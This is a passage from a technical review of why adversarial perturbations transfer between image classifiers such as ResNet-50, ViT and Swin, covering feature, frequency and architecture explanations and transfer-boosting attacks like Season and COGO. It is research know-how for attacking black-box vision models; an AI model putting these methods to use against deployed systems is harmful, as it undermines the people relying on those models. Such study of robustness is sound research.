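The best-known explanation for why independently trained models have aligned gradients comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain many faint patterns that predict the label but that a small perturbation can reverse. Training rewards a classifier for using any pattern that predicts the label, whether or not people can see it. Two models trained on similar data will therefore learn many of the same fragile patterns, and a perturbation that reverses them will fool both.

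Their definitions are for two classes, with labels $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. It is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after the worst allowed perturbation:

$$\mathbb E\,[\,y f(x)\,]\ge\rho>0,\qquad \mathbb E\Big[\inf_{\delta}\,y f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma>0 .$$

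A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition but not the second.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a wrong label and perturbed the image until a standard network predicted that label. To a person, the perturbed images look unchanged, so their new labels look wrong. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary images with correct labels. With randomly chosen wrong labels, the networks reached 63.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Normal training gave 95.3% and 96.6%.

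The perturbations might have added faint traces of ordinary, robust features, which Gabriel Goh found could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment gave every image of a given class the same wrong label, so relying on robust features would lead to wrong answers on the test images. Accuracy fell to 43.7% and 64.4%, still far higher than guessing would achieve.

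The experiment most relevant to transfer trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the ResNet-50's perturbations after normal training. Shared features would produce this result, but five architectures is a small sample, and those that work most like ResNet-50 might score higher on both measures for another reason. The paper also predates ViT and Swin, so the experiment tested neither.

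Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, argue that robust and non-robust features are more entangled than this picture suggests, so a perturbation that looks like noise can still be related to meaningful features. They used this relationship to make targeted perturbations that transfer well.

If shared features cause transfer, perturbations should transfer better between models trained on the same data. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) tested this in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, using 60 detectors that classify a face image as real or manipulated. The detectors cover every combination of six architectures (including ViT-B/16 and Swin-T), two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and the transfer rates count only manipulated images that the target had detected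 before the attack.

Mamede and colleagues compared otherwise matched pairs of detectors and found that sharing training data raised the transfer rate by 19.0 percentage points and sharing pretraining raised it by 21.3. The attack's perturbations had to survive small rotations, shifts, changes of scale and noise. With AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks without that requirement, the increases were 3.2 and 9.4 points, and sharing the exact architecture mattered most. Shared data therefore seems to cause transfer, but how much depends on the attack. The study didn't measure gradients, and it trained each detector only once.

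### Quirks of a single model

Some adversarial perturbations don't rely on predictive patterns. Preetum Nakkiran designed perturbations not to transfer between models and found that a network can't learn to classify normal images from them. Ilyas and colleagues accept this result and say that non-robust features needn't be the only cause of adversarial examples.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call perturbations of this other kind "adversarial bugs" and propose a way to detect them. They train four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting weights and average the copies' outputs, written $\tilde f$. They then measure how much the perturbation changes this average:

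$$JS_\Delta=\frac{JS\big(\tilde f(x)\,\|\,\tilde f(x')\big)}{\rho}.$$

$JS$ is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and $\rho$ is the average distance between the outputs for ordinary images of the two classes involved. A value near 1 means the copies' outputs change as much as if the picture had been replaced by a real image of the other class. A value near 0 means their outputs hardly change, so the perturbation exploits something peculiar to the attacked model.

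On a standard ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the share of successful targeted perturbations with a value below 0.10 fell steeply as the budget grew:

| Budget | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

Exploiting a quirk of one model apparently takes a smaller perturbation than reversing a feature that models share. Once the perturbation budget is large enough for both, the attack mostly changes shared features.

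The measure risks circularity because it classifies a perturbation as feature-based precisely when it transfers to the copies. Crawford and colleagues therefore looked for other differences between ordinary perturbations and ones made deliberately not to transfer. When they applied the random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes used in training, the ordinary perturbations still produced the intended wrong label 95.1% of the time, and the non-transferring ones only 3.9% of the time. Images with non-transferring perturbations returned to their original label in 85.7% of cases. Networks trained on relabelled images with non-transferring perturbations reached 11.3% accuracy with random labels and 7.8% with fixed ones, close to guessing. Those trained on ordinary perturbations reached 62.0% and 33.4%.

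The loss around a bug also has a sharp minimum. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. With this method, the share below 0.10 at a budget of 1/255 fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, while the average budget needed to change features stayed at about 3.3/255. This supports the view that the two weaknesses are separate.

These results may also explain why the choice of attack mattered so much for the deepfake detectors. An attack that must survive rotations and shifts can't rely on bugs that disappear under such changes, so it has to use features learned from the data. Mamede and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

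The copies in Crawford and colleagues' test all have the same architecture as the attacked model, so the test would count a pattern that every ResNet-50 learns from CIFAR-10 as a feature even if no ViT learned it. Quirks almost disappear at 8/255 in their experiment, yet plain attacks from ResNet-50 seldom fool ViT on ImageNet even at 16/255. The datasets differ, so the comparison is only suggestive, but many of the transferable patterns may well be ones that mainly convolutional networks use.

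### Wrong classes that lie close to every image

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, explain adversarial examples by the sheer extent of each class in image space. For a given class, they consider all images that a network assigns to it with high confidence, usually above 90%. They sample this set by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network is confident enough. They then estimate the number of directions in which the samples spread, using the participation ratio

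$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where the $\lambda_j$ are the variances along the samples' principal directions.

For a standard network on CIFAR-10, the set of inputs the network assigns to a class has about 3,060 out of 3,072 possible dimensions, whereas real images of a class spread over about 10. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the set has more than 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for real images. The result is similar for CLIP, a model that matches images to text, with a ViT-B/32 image encoder, so high dimensionality isn't limited to convolutional networks. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to nearly every image, so a small change to an image can reach it. Across 18 networks on CIFAR-10, the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, though even the most robust had about 250 dimensions.

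Salvatore and colleagues ran no transfer experiments, and their theory implies little about transfer. It can explain why each model has a wrong class close to a given image, but not why a wrong class should lie in the same direction for two models. Szegedy and colleagues' MNIST experiment showed that direction matters, because random noise fooled the second network far less often than transferred perturbations of similar strength. If the size of the misclassified regions were enough for transfer, the noise should have fooled that network far more often.

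The paper also criticises the shared-features account. It argues that if fragile features fully explained vulnerability, robust models would merely not use them, whereas the classes of these models shrink in dimension as a whole. This objection leaves open whether models that do use fragile features use the same ones.

### What each explanation implies for convolutional networks, ViT and Swin

If gradient alignment decides transfer, the best surrogate for a given target should be the one whose gradients align best with the target's. Attacks from ViT should fool Swin more often than attacks from ResNet-50 do only if ViT's gradients are closer to Swin's, or if ViT's loss is steadier. Fooling rates can also differ between targets because of their margins and gradient sizes, which would explain how ViT's perturbations can fool VGG-16 more often than they fool Swin.

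If the shared-features account is right, perturbations computed on any of the three architectures should fool the other two to some degree when all are trained on ImageNet, with architecture affecting which features each model learns. The account could be tested directly by training ViT-B/16 and Swin-B on relabelled images made with a standard ResNet-50. Swin-B should then reach higher accuracy on normal images, because plain attacks computed on ResNet-50 fool Swin more often than ViT.

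If most perturbations exploited quirks of a single model, transfer would be rare even between two copies of ViT-B/16 trained from different starting weights. Attacks that average over altered images would also transfer better than plain ones, because averaging would filter out those quirks. The exponential-misalignment account does not rank pairs of models by how well perturbations transfer between them.

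The simplest version of the gradient explanation has difficulty accounting for transfer between standard models. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared the input gradients of ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B on 100 images. They replaced each gradient entry with +1, −1 or, if it was very small, 0, and calculated the cosine similarity between the resulting maps. The similarity was close to zero for every pair of standard models and clearly positive only between adversarially trained ones. Some perturbations still transferred between the standard models. The rates below use ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 500 images that all the models classified correctly before the attack. The OPS attack averages gradients over altered versions of the image and the surrogate.

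| Attack | Goal | Budget | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Swin-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | any wrong label | 4/255 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 3.6% |
| PGD | any wrong label | 16/255 | 8.8% | 3.0% | 6.8% |
| OPS | any wrong label | 4/255 | 21.8% | 8.2% | 13.0% |
| OPS | any wrong label | 16/255 | 83.4% | 65.0% | 67.2% |
| PGD | one chosen label | 16/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OPS | one chosen label | 16/255 | 20.2% | 10.6% | 4.4% |

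The near-zero similarity fits the low PGD rates but not the OPS rates, which come from the same models under a different attack. Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a budget of 16/255 can damage an image enough to cause errors without any shared adversarial direction. Such damage may account for part of the 65.0% on ViT-B, but it would very rarely produce one chosen label out of 1,000, and OPS does so on 10.6% of images. The two models must therefore share some directions that the similarity measure misses.

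It could miss them in several ways. The maps give every entry above the threshold the same weight, whereas the rise in the target's loss depends on the size of the target's entries. In the three-value example, the sign maps have a cosine of only 0.33, although the perturbation achieves half of the largest possible rise. In a real image, thousands of small entries with almost random signs could hide agreement among the large ones. A similarity of 0.03 would also be mistaken for zero, although it is more than ten times what chance would typically produce and might be enough to fool the target on images with narrow margins.

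The maps also describe only the clean image. If the models' losses are jagged, the gradient there may mostly reflect local detail, and two losses can differ in that detail while sharing a broader slope, as the two zigzags do. That would explain why averaging helps so much. One could test this by measuring $A$ at every step of a PGD attack and an OPS attack that start from the same image and use the same pair of models. If the explanation is right, $A$ should be clearly higher along the OPS path.

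## Which differences in architecture reduce transfer

ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B differ in so many ways that comparing just these three can't show which differences matter for transfer. A larger collection is more useful because many of its models share some components and differ in others. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers to find which components best predict how often perturbations transfer between them.

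### Mutual transfer among 69 classifiers

Their similarity score depends on how often each of two models misclassifies images perturbed on the other. Let $A$ and $B$ be the models, $x_A$ and $x_B$ the versions of an image $x$ perturbed on each, and $X_{AB}$ the set of images that both classify correctly before the attack. The score is

$$S(A,B)=\ln\max\Big\{c,\ \frac{100}{2|X_{AB}|}\sum_{x\in X_{AB}}\big[\mathbb 1(A(x_B)\neq y)+\mathbb 1(B(x_A)\neq y)\big]\Big\}.$$

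The small constant $c$ keeps the logarithm defined when nothing transfers. The other expression in the braces is the average of the two transfer rates in percent, so $e^S$ converts a score back into a rate. If every perturbation transferred, the score would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.61.

Hwang and colleagues computed the perturbations on 5,000 validation images, using 50 steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. They chose only models that were between 79% and 83% accurate, to keep differences in accuracy from distorting the scores. They also left out models trained on extra data, trained to imitate another network, or built for unusually small or large images.

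Averaging the two directions of transfer can hide a large asymmetry. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* reports results for a 40-step PGD attack at 16/255. It counts only images that every surrogate classified correctly before the attack and that fooled the surrogate being attacked. Perturbations from ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50 on 10.2% of these images, while those from ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16 on 2.3%. The similarity score would reflect only the average, 6.3%.

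Hwang and colleagues also measured transfer between models that share an architecture. They trained or collected dozens of versions of ResNet-50 and of ViT-S, a smaller ViT with 16×16 patches. The table shows their average scores converted to rates.

| What differs between the two models | ResNet-50: score | Rate | ViT-S: score | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 4.23 | 69% | 4.21 | 67% |
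| Settings such as learning rate | 4.05 | 57% | 4.22 | 68% |
| Training regime | 3.27 | 26% | 3.44 | 31% |

The average score over all pairs of the 69 architectures is 2.73, which corresponds to a rate of about 15%. Because the scores are logarithms, converting an average score back to a rate gives roughly a geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when rates vary. For two pairs with rates of 5% and 45%, the geometric mean is 15% and the ordinary average is 25%.

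Hwang and colleagues conclude that architecture separates models more than training does, but their results support this less firmly than they suggest, because their comparison of architectures also varies training. Changing the training regime, for example by using different data augmentation or self-supervised learning, cuts the transfer rate between two ResNet-50s from 69% to 26%. The rate between the 69 architectures is 15%, but those models also differ in training recipe, as Hwang and colleagues acknowledge. Training alone could therefore account for 43 of the 54 percentage points between 69% and 15%.

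That calculation probably overstates the role of training. Two of the ResNet-50s were trained on about a billion unlabelled images, whereas none of the 69 models was trained on extra data, so the training recipes of the 69 may differ less than those of the ResNet-50s. Still, a low transfer rate between, say, a ResNet-50 and a Swin-T from a model library is weak evidence about architecture unless the two were trained similarly.

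The score also can't explain transfer by itself, because it is a transfer rate. Klause and Bunzel avoided this circularity by measuring how similarly the layers of two networks respond to the same images. They could predict transfer rates from this similarity for some attacks, but the accuracy varied with the data, and they tested only convolutional networks.

### The input layer and the place of Swin

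To find out which components matter, Hwang and colleagues described each model by 13 features, such as normalisation type, activation function and whether it uses group convolutions. They then trained a set of decision trees to predict a pair's score from the features that differ between the two models. They shuffled one feature at a time to measure how much the predictions relied on it.

The base architecture (convolutional network, transformer, MLP or a hybrid) affected transfer most. The design of the input layer, which turns pixels into the first feature map, affected it about as much as normalisation, activation and the presence of attention. Depthwise convolution had very little effect.

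Hwang and colleagues also sorted the models into ten clusters by their scores. Four of the clusters are relevant to ResNet-50, ViT and Swin:

| Typical input layer | Models in the cluster |
|---|---|
| 16×16 patches | ViT-S, DeiT-S, DeiT-B, ConViT-B, CrossViT-B, ResMLP-S24, gMLP-S |
| 4×4 patches | Swin-T, a searched variant of Swin-T, ConvNeXt-T, two Twins models, CoaT-Lite Small, NesT-T, ResMLP-B24 |
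| 7×7 convolution moving two pixels at a time | ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and ten other convolutional networks |
| Various | ViT-B with 32×32 patches, a ViT with a convolutional front end, five convolutional networks |

All seven models that cut the image into separate 16×16 patches are in one cluster, and all seven that use 4×4 patches are in another. The only other model in either cluster, ResMLP-B24, uses 8×8 patches. The clusters match patch size much more closely than they match the use of self-attention. ResMLP-S24 and gMLP-S, which have no self-attention, are in the same cluster as ViT-S, and ConvNeXt-T, which also has none, is in the same cluster as Swin-T. Convolutional networks with added self-attention blocks mostly form their own clusters, separate from the plain transformers.

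However, the input layer may not be the cause. Every model with 4×4 patches also uses layer normalisation and the GELU activation, and merges positions in stages. When features occur together this often, shuffling one at a time can't reliably show which of them matters. The models with 4×4 patches are also fairly recent, so their training recipes may be similar.

Swin-T clusters with ConvNeXt-T, apart from both ResNet-50 and the plain 16×16-patch transformers, although researchers often describe Swin as a compromise between a convolutional network and a transformer. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (2023), for example, treats ConvNeXt and ViT as opposite extremes and Swin as one of the architectures in between. Given the clustering, a small feature map that shrinks in stages and a 4×4 input layer may affect transfer more than the choice between windowed attention and convolution.

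By the same reasoning, ConvNeXt-B is a natural surrogate for attacks on Swin-B, which shares its input layer and staged layout with Swin-T. But the study does not include Swin-B. Even when trained only on ImageNet, Swin-B slightly exceeds the study's accuracy limit, and many available versions were also trained on a larger set of images. Also, two models being in the same cluster does not establish a particular transfer rate between them, because the clustering uses each model's similarity to the whole collection.

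The available rates for Swin-B are consistent with this but don't test it. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, PGD perturbations from ViT-B/16 fooled Swin-B on 14.0% of the counted images, and those from ResNet-50 did so on 2.9%. Perturbations from Swin-B fooled an average of 2.7 of the 18 models tested, counting Swin-B itself, compared with 5.1 for those from ViT-B/16. None of the 18 was a ConvNeXt, so the set had no model closely related to Swin-B.

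A fairer experiment would compare models that differ as little as possible. *Finding Differences Between Transformers and ConvNets Using Counterfactual Simulation Testing* (2022) identifies five ConvNeXt–Swin pairs with nearly equal parameter counts and ImageNet accuracy, but uses them to study natural changes such as occlusion, not adversarial transfer. Measuring transfer within each pair, and from both members to a ViT trained with the same recipe, would show how much attention matters when the layout stays the same.

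### Why patch size could matter

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability* (2023) described transfer between transformers with the same patch size as "extremely high". In its tests, patch size affected transfer more than model size did, but it made no consistent difference when the target was a convolutional network.

Matching patch sizes don't guarantee "extremely high" transfer. PGD perturbations from ViT-B/16 fooled ViT-S/16 on 57.6% of images but DeiT-B/16 on only 29.5%. DeiT-B/16 has the same patch size and essentially the same layout as ViT-B/16 and differs mainly in its training, so a different training recipe evidently reduces transfer even when the patch grids match.

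The way a gradient passes through the input layer suggests why the grid might matter. ViT maps the pixel values $x_p$ of each patch to a token $z_p$ with a matrix $E$, so the input gradient for that patch is

$$\nabla_{x_p}J=E^{\top}\nabla_{z_p}J .$$

A ViT applies the same embedding matrix $E$ to every patch, so each 16×16 block of the input gradient is a mixture of the same learned patterns. These patterns need not continue smoothly into the next block. *On the interplay of adversarial robustness and architecture components* (2022) cites a 2021 observation that perturbations made on ViTs show a grid resembling the token grid.

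Models whose patch borders fall at the same pixels may respond to the same blocky patterns. Swin-B has borders every four pixels, so it shares all of ViT-B/16's borders, but most of its own lie inside a ViT-B/16 patch. This explanation also fits ViT-B with 32×32 patches, which falls outside the cluster of 16×16 models, but it is untested. A test could shift a finished perturbation by eight pixels both horizontally and vertically, which would misalign it with a 16×16 grid but not with a 4×4 one. The explanation would be supported if this shift, compared with a 16-pixel shift, reduced transfer to ViT-B/16 more than to Swin-B.

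### High and low spatial frequencies

Another explanation, given in many papers, is that convolutional networks and transformers are sensitive to different spatial frequencies. A spatial frequency is the number of times a pattern repeats across the image. In an image 224 pixels wide, the finest pattern alternates from one pixel to the next, so it repeats 112 times. Large shapes and gradual changes in brightness consist mostly of low frequencies, while fur, fabric and sharp edges require high ones. A Fourier transform expresses an image or a gradient as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The energy in a frequency band is the sum of the squared amplitudes of its waves.

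Hwang and colleagues repeat a claim by Park and Kim that convolution acts as a high-pass filter and self-attention as a low-pass filter. The reasoning is that attention averages over tokens, which smooths out rapid variation, whereas convolution weights can be negative, so a convolution can subtract neighbouring values. For example, a convolution with the weights 1 and −1 side by side outputs the difference between two neighbouring values, which is zero in a uniform area and large at an edge.

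This reasoning applies to feature maps, but not necessarily to pixels. ViT-B/16's 14×14 token grid can represent patterns that repeat at most seven times across the image. Attention can smooth variation between patches, but finer detail within a patch reaches the tokens through the patch-embedding matrix $E$, which can respond to any frequency. A ViT could therefore smooth its tokens heavily and still have an input gradient full of fine detail.

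High frequencies in a convolutional network's gradient may also come from the way the network shrinks its feature maps. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives an example in which a 2×2 filter with three weights of 1 and one of −1 moves over a uniform 16×16 image two pixels at a time. The gradient of the summed outputs is −1 at one pixel in every 2×2 block and 1 at the other three. Although the image is uniform, the gradient contains a pattern that repeats every two pixels, which is the highest frequency the image can hold.

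The max-pooling after ResNet-50's first layer has a similar effect. During backpropagation, it passes the gradient only to the largest value in each neighbourhood. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced the high-frequency power in a ResNet-50's gradients mainly to max-pooling, and found much less of it in networks with average pooling.

ResNet-50 uses max-pooling in its input layer, but ViT-B/16, Swin-B and ConvNeXt do not. The difference in gradients between ResNet-50 and the transformers may therefore come more from how the models reduce resolution than from attention. That would also fit the clustering, which groups ConvNeXt-T with Swin-T rather than ResNet-50. A simple test would be to measure ConvNeXt's gradient spectrum, which should resemble Swin's if the input layer is responsible.

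### Measured spectra

*Season* (2026), whose baseline rates appear above, provides the most direct comparison. Wang, Gao and Xu measured the ratio of high-frequency to low-frequency energy in the input gradient on ImageNet and found 1.75 for ResNet-50 and 0.88 for ViT-B/16. If the two bands cover the whole spectrum, 64% of ResNet-50's gradient energy is at high frequencies, compared with 47% of ViT-B/16's. These shares depend on the cutoff between high and low frequencies.

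Earlier results disagree about the direction of the difference. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (2021) filtered PGD perturbations by frequency and found that ViTs resist high-frequency perturbations better than convolutional networks do. Adding convolutional blocks to a ViT weakened this resistance. *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners* (2021) found that perturbations for ViT-B/16 spread over almost the whole spectrum, while those for ResNet-50 were concentrated at low frequencies. That experiment used DeepFool, an attack that looks for a very small perturbation that changes the label. Its perturbations needn't have the same spectrum as the gradient at the clean image, so the two findings don't strictly contradict each other, but they do show that it is too simple to call convolutional networks high-frequency models.

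Even if Season's ratios are right, a difference in energy doesn't by itself prevent transfer. Let $h_s$ and $h_t$ be the shares of high-frequency energy in the surrogate's and the target's gradients, and let $c_L$ and $c_H$ be the cosines between the two gradients within the low and high bands. Waves from separate bands have a dot product of zero, so the overall cosine is

$$\cos\theta=\sqrt{(1-h_s)(1-h_t)}\;c_L+\sqrt{h_s h_t}\;c_H .$$

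With Season's values for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, the two square roots are 0.44 and 0.55. If the models agreed perfectly within each band, the cosine would be 0.99, so the different energy shares would lower it by only about 0.01.

The frequency explanation works only if the models agree less at high frequencies than at low ones. If they don't agree at all at high frequencies ($c_H=0$), the cosine is $0.44\,c_L$, and removing the high band from ResNet-50's gradient would raise it to $0.73\,c_L$. If they agreed equally well in both bands, removing the high band would lower the cosine by about a quarter. Testing the explanation therefore requires $c_L$ and $c_H$, but Season reports only the energies.

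Some indirect evidence supports low agreement at high frequencies. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which concerns attacks on language models that accept images, cites an earlier analysis that places the surrogate-specific part of the gradient mostly in the high-frequency band. But this is weak evidence about particular pairs, such as Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, which might well agree on fine detail because they use the same patch size.

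Hwang and colleagues provide evidence against frequency as the main explanation. They recalculated the scores of eight models, including ViT-S, Swin-T and ResNet-101, with several other attacks. Scores from a version of PGD restricted to low frequencies still correlated strongly with those from ordinary PGD. Transfer between the same pairs of models therefore tends to be poor even when the perturbation contains little high-frequency detail, so the models must also differ in how they use low frequencies.

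### What is known about Swin's frequencies

Nobody appears to have published a comparable spectrum of input gradients for Swin-B or Swin-T. Two studies provide partial substitutes by attacking Swin-B directly and examining which frequencies make the attack work.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, worked mainly with CIFAR-10. They perturbed each image using the model under test, removed all frequencies above a limit, and gradually raised the limit. They filtered clean images the same way, because filtering alone also causes errors. For convolutional networks, accuracy was almost the same on perturbed and clean images when only low frequencies remained. As the limit rose, accuracy on perturbed images increased to about 40% and then fell to zero.

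ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B already showed a gap of 10 to 20 points at low frequencies. Perturbations for Swin-B therefore resemble those for ViT-B/16 in this respect, and they keep part of their effect when fine detail is removed. However, CIFAR-10 images are so small that the frequency limits don't correspond directly to those for ImageNet.

In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) attacked ImageNet-trained models by altering either pixel values or the waves that make up an image. For the waves, they could change the magnitude, which is a wave's strength, or the phase, which determines where its peaks lie. They compared results at equal image quality. Changing pixels worked best against ResNet-50, while changing phases worked best against ViT-B/16 and Swin-B. Swin-B was more vulnerable than ViT-B/16 to changes in magnitude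 and phase.

The phase attack distorted mostly high frequencies when the target was ResNet-50 and mostly low frequencies for the other models shown. Restricting the attack to the highest frequencies made it stronger against ResNet-50 and much weaker against ViT-B. A surrogate's perturbation that consists almost entirely of high frequencies should therefore transfer relatively poorly to ViT-B. The same may be true of Swin-B, since it responded similarly to phase changes.

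Training can also change these sensitivities. Kim and colleagues found that DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network, was most vulnerable to pixel changes, as the ResNets were. A version trained without the convolutional teacher was more vulnerable to phase changes, as ViT-B/16 was. The two versions have nearly the same architecture, so a model's frequency sensitivities can't be inferred from its use of attention.

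In these experiments Swin-B resembles ViT-B/16, whereas in Hwang and colleagues' clusters Swin-T is closer to ConvNeXt-T. The results are compatible, because neither frequency study included a ConvNeXt. ConvNeXt may also react strongly to low frequencies, in which case the contrast would be between ResNet-style networks and newer designs that cut the image into patches.

### Splitting the gradient into two bands

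Wang, Gao and Xu designed *Season* to keep ResNet-50's high frequencies from dominating the perturbation. At each step, the method blurs the surrogate's gradient $g$ with a Gaussian kernel $K$ and treats what the blur removes as a second gradient:

$$g^L=K*g,\qquad g^H=g-g^L .$$

The blur kernel covers 5×5 pixels and has a standard deviation of one pixel. This blur is so narrow that the "low" band includes patterns that repeat every five pixels or so, or over longer distances. The band therefore contains a good deal of texture as well as large shapes.

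Season scales each part by its average absolute value, which keeps the stronger one from dominating. It then reduces the high-frequency part by 30% everywhere except at the 15% of pixels where the clean image's gradient is smallest. Wang, Gao and Xu assume that these pixels are mostly background. Each part has its own momentum and takes its own sign steps, which gives two perturbations, $\delta^L$ and $\delta^H$. Before adding them, the method removes from $\delta^H$ whatever points along $\delta^L$:

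$$\hat\delta^H=\delta^H-\frac{\delta^H\cdot\delta^L}{\|\delta^L\|_2^2}\,\delta^L .$$

The purpose is to prevent the fine detail from cancelling the coarser pattern. Finally, the method clips the sum to the budget.

Wang, Gao and Xu added this procedure, Season, to eight existing attacks from ResNet-50, with the same budget and the same 5,000 images as in their baseline tests. For plain MI-FGSM, Season raised the rate from 29.3% to 34.8% on ViT-B/16 and from 45.7% to 49.4% on Swin-T. The gains were smaller for an attack that already resizes the image at random, from 53.4% to 55.6% on ViT-B/16 and from 69.9% to 70.5% on Swin-T. The average gain over the eight attacks and eight targets was 6.6 percentage points.

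Averaged over the eight attacks, Season's gain is 6.0 points on ViT-B/16, 5.8 on Swin-T and 7.0 on the five convolutional targets, even though the convolutional targets had less room to improve because most of their rates were already high. If the gain came from correcting a frequency mismatch, it should be larger on the transformers than on the convolutional networks. Season apparently makes perturbations transfer better in general, without narrowing the gap between architectures.

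A test of the method's individual parts on 1,024 images gives slightly more support to the frequency idea. Separating the frequency bands raised MI-FGSM's success rate on ViT-B/16 from 29.9% to 33.9%, while the rate on ResNet-101 stayed at about 90%. Removing the overlap between the two perturbations raised the ViT-B/16 rate further, to 36.1%. Favouring the background then lowered it to 35.1%, although it raised the rate on ResNet-101.

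The method is also much less effective with some other surrogates. The next table shows the change in the average rate over the eight targets, again on 1,024 images.

| Surrogate | MI-FGSM, 8/255 | MI-FGSM, 16/255 | Random resizing, 8/255 | Random resizing, 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | +0.3 | +1.1 | +0.2 | −0.3 |
| GoogLeNet | +0.8 | +1.6 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| MobileNet-V2 | +1.7 | +2.3 | +1.0 | +0.2 |
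| ResNet-50 | +0.9 | +2.2 | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| VGG-19 | +3.0 | +3.6 | +0.8 | +0.8 |

Changes of a few tenths of a point are too small to mean much. Even for ResNet-50 with MI-FGSM at 16/255, the gain here is 2.2 points, compared with 4.1 in the main experiment. Plain MI-FGSM reached 65.8% with the 1.6/255 steps used here and 63.7% with the main experiment's 2/255 steps, so about half of the larger gain may come from a step size that didn't suit the baseline. The two experiments also used different images, so this explanation is somewhat uncertain. All five surrogates are convolutional, so these results don't show whether splitting the gradient would help an attack from ViT-B/16 or Swin-B.

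### Strengthening the middle and low frequencies

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, started from transformers instead. They argue that transformers trained on the same data rely on similar middle and low frequencies but respond to high frequencies in different ways. Their method, COGO, therefore changes the image before the surrogate processes it. It adds random noise, converts the image to frequencies with a discrete cosine transform (a relative of the Fourier transform), and multiplies each coefficient $X$ by

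$$1+\gamma E,$$

where $E$ is the coefficient's normalised magnitude and $\gamma$ is usually 1. Most of the energy in natural photographs is at low frequencies, so these grow most. The method also applies a random mask before converting the result back to pixels.

A second component reduces some of the gradients inside the surrogate's attention layers. Depending on the model, these are gradients in channels that carry overlapping information or gradients from extra tokens used during training. Gao and colleagues regard both as specific to the surrogate.

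COGO was tested with ten steps and a perturbation limit of 8/255 on 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation images. The comparison included GNS-HFA, an earlier attack that evens out gradients and uses random noise to strengthen high frequencies. Visformer-S is a transformer with convolutional parts.

| Surrogate | Target | MI-FGSM | GNS-HFA | COGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | DeiT-B | 51.2% | 64.6% | 80.7% |
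| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-101 | 16.0% | 25.9% | 35.9% |
| Visformer-S | ViT-B/16 | 18.5% | 49.1% | 55.2% |
| Visformer-S | ResNet-101 | 25.0% | 68.4% | 72.7% |

COGO improves on MI-FGSM, and its frequency component contributes more than its gradient component. Used alone, the frequency component raised the average attack success rate on transformers from 46.6% to 72.6%, and the gradient component raised it to 62.4%. All the surrogates were transformers. Swin was neither a surrogate nor a target, so the results are not direct evidence about Swin-B.

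It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from frequency. The frequency component raised the average rate on ordinary convolutional networks by 25.7 points, almost as much as on transformers (25.9). Such similar gains would be expected if coarser patterns transfer better to every kind of target, but they are hard to explain if convolutional networks depend mainly on high frequencies.

COGO's gain may also come from showing the surrogate a randomly altered image at each step, which makes it harder for the perturbation to exploit details of one particular input. GNS-HFA also alters the image randomly, and it outperforms MI-FGSM by a wide margin in all four rows of the table even though it strengthens high frequencies instead of low ones. Keeping COGO's noise and mask but setting $\gamma$ to zero would separate the two effects, because any remaining gain couldn't come from strengthening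 low frequencies.

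## Averaging and filtering the surrogate's gradient

COGO and GNS-HFA both change the image at random before each gradient computation, and those changes may account for much of their gain. Many other attacks similarly compute the surrogate's gradient at several slightly different points, or filter it, and then update the perturbation with the smoothed result.

### Why averaging can help

Suppose the surrogate's gradient is the sum of two parts. One has length 1 and also appears in other classifiers' gradients. The other is noise of length 3 that depends on the exact point where the surrogate computes the gradient. The two parts are almost perpendicular, because a random direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions is almost perpendicular to any fixed one. The whole gradient therefore has length $\sqrt{1^2+3^2}\approx 3.16$, and its cosine with the shared part is about 0.32. Averaging nine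 such gradients leaves the shared part at length 1 and shrinks the noise by a factor of $\sqrt 9$, from 3 to 1. The cosine rises to $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.71.

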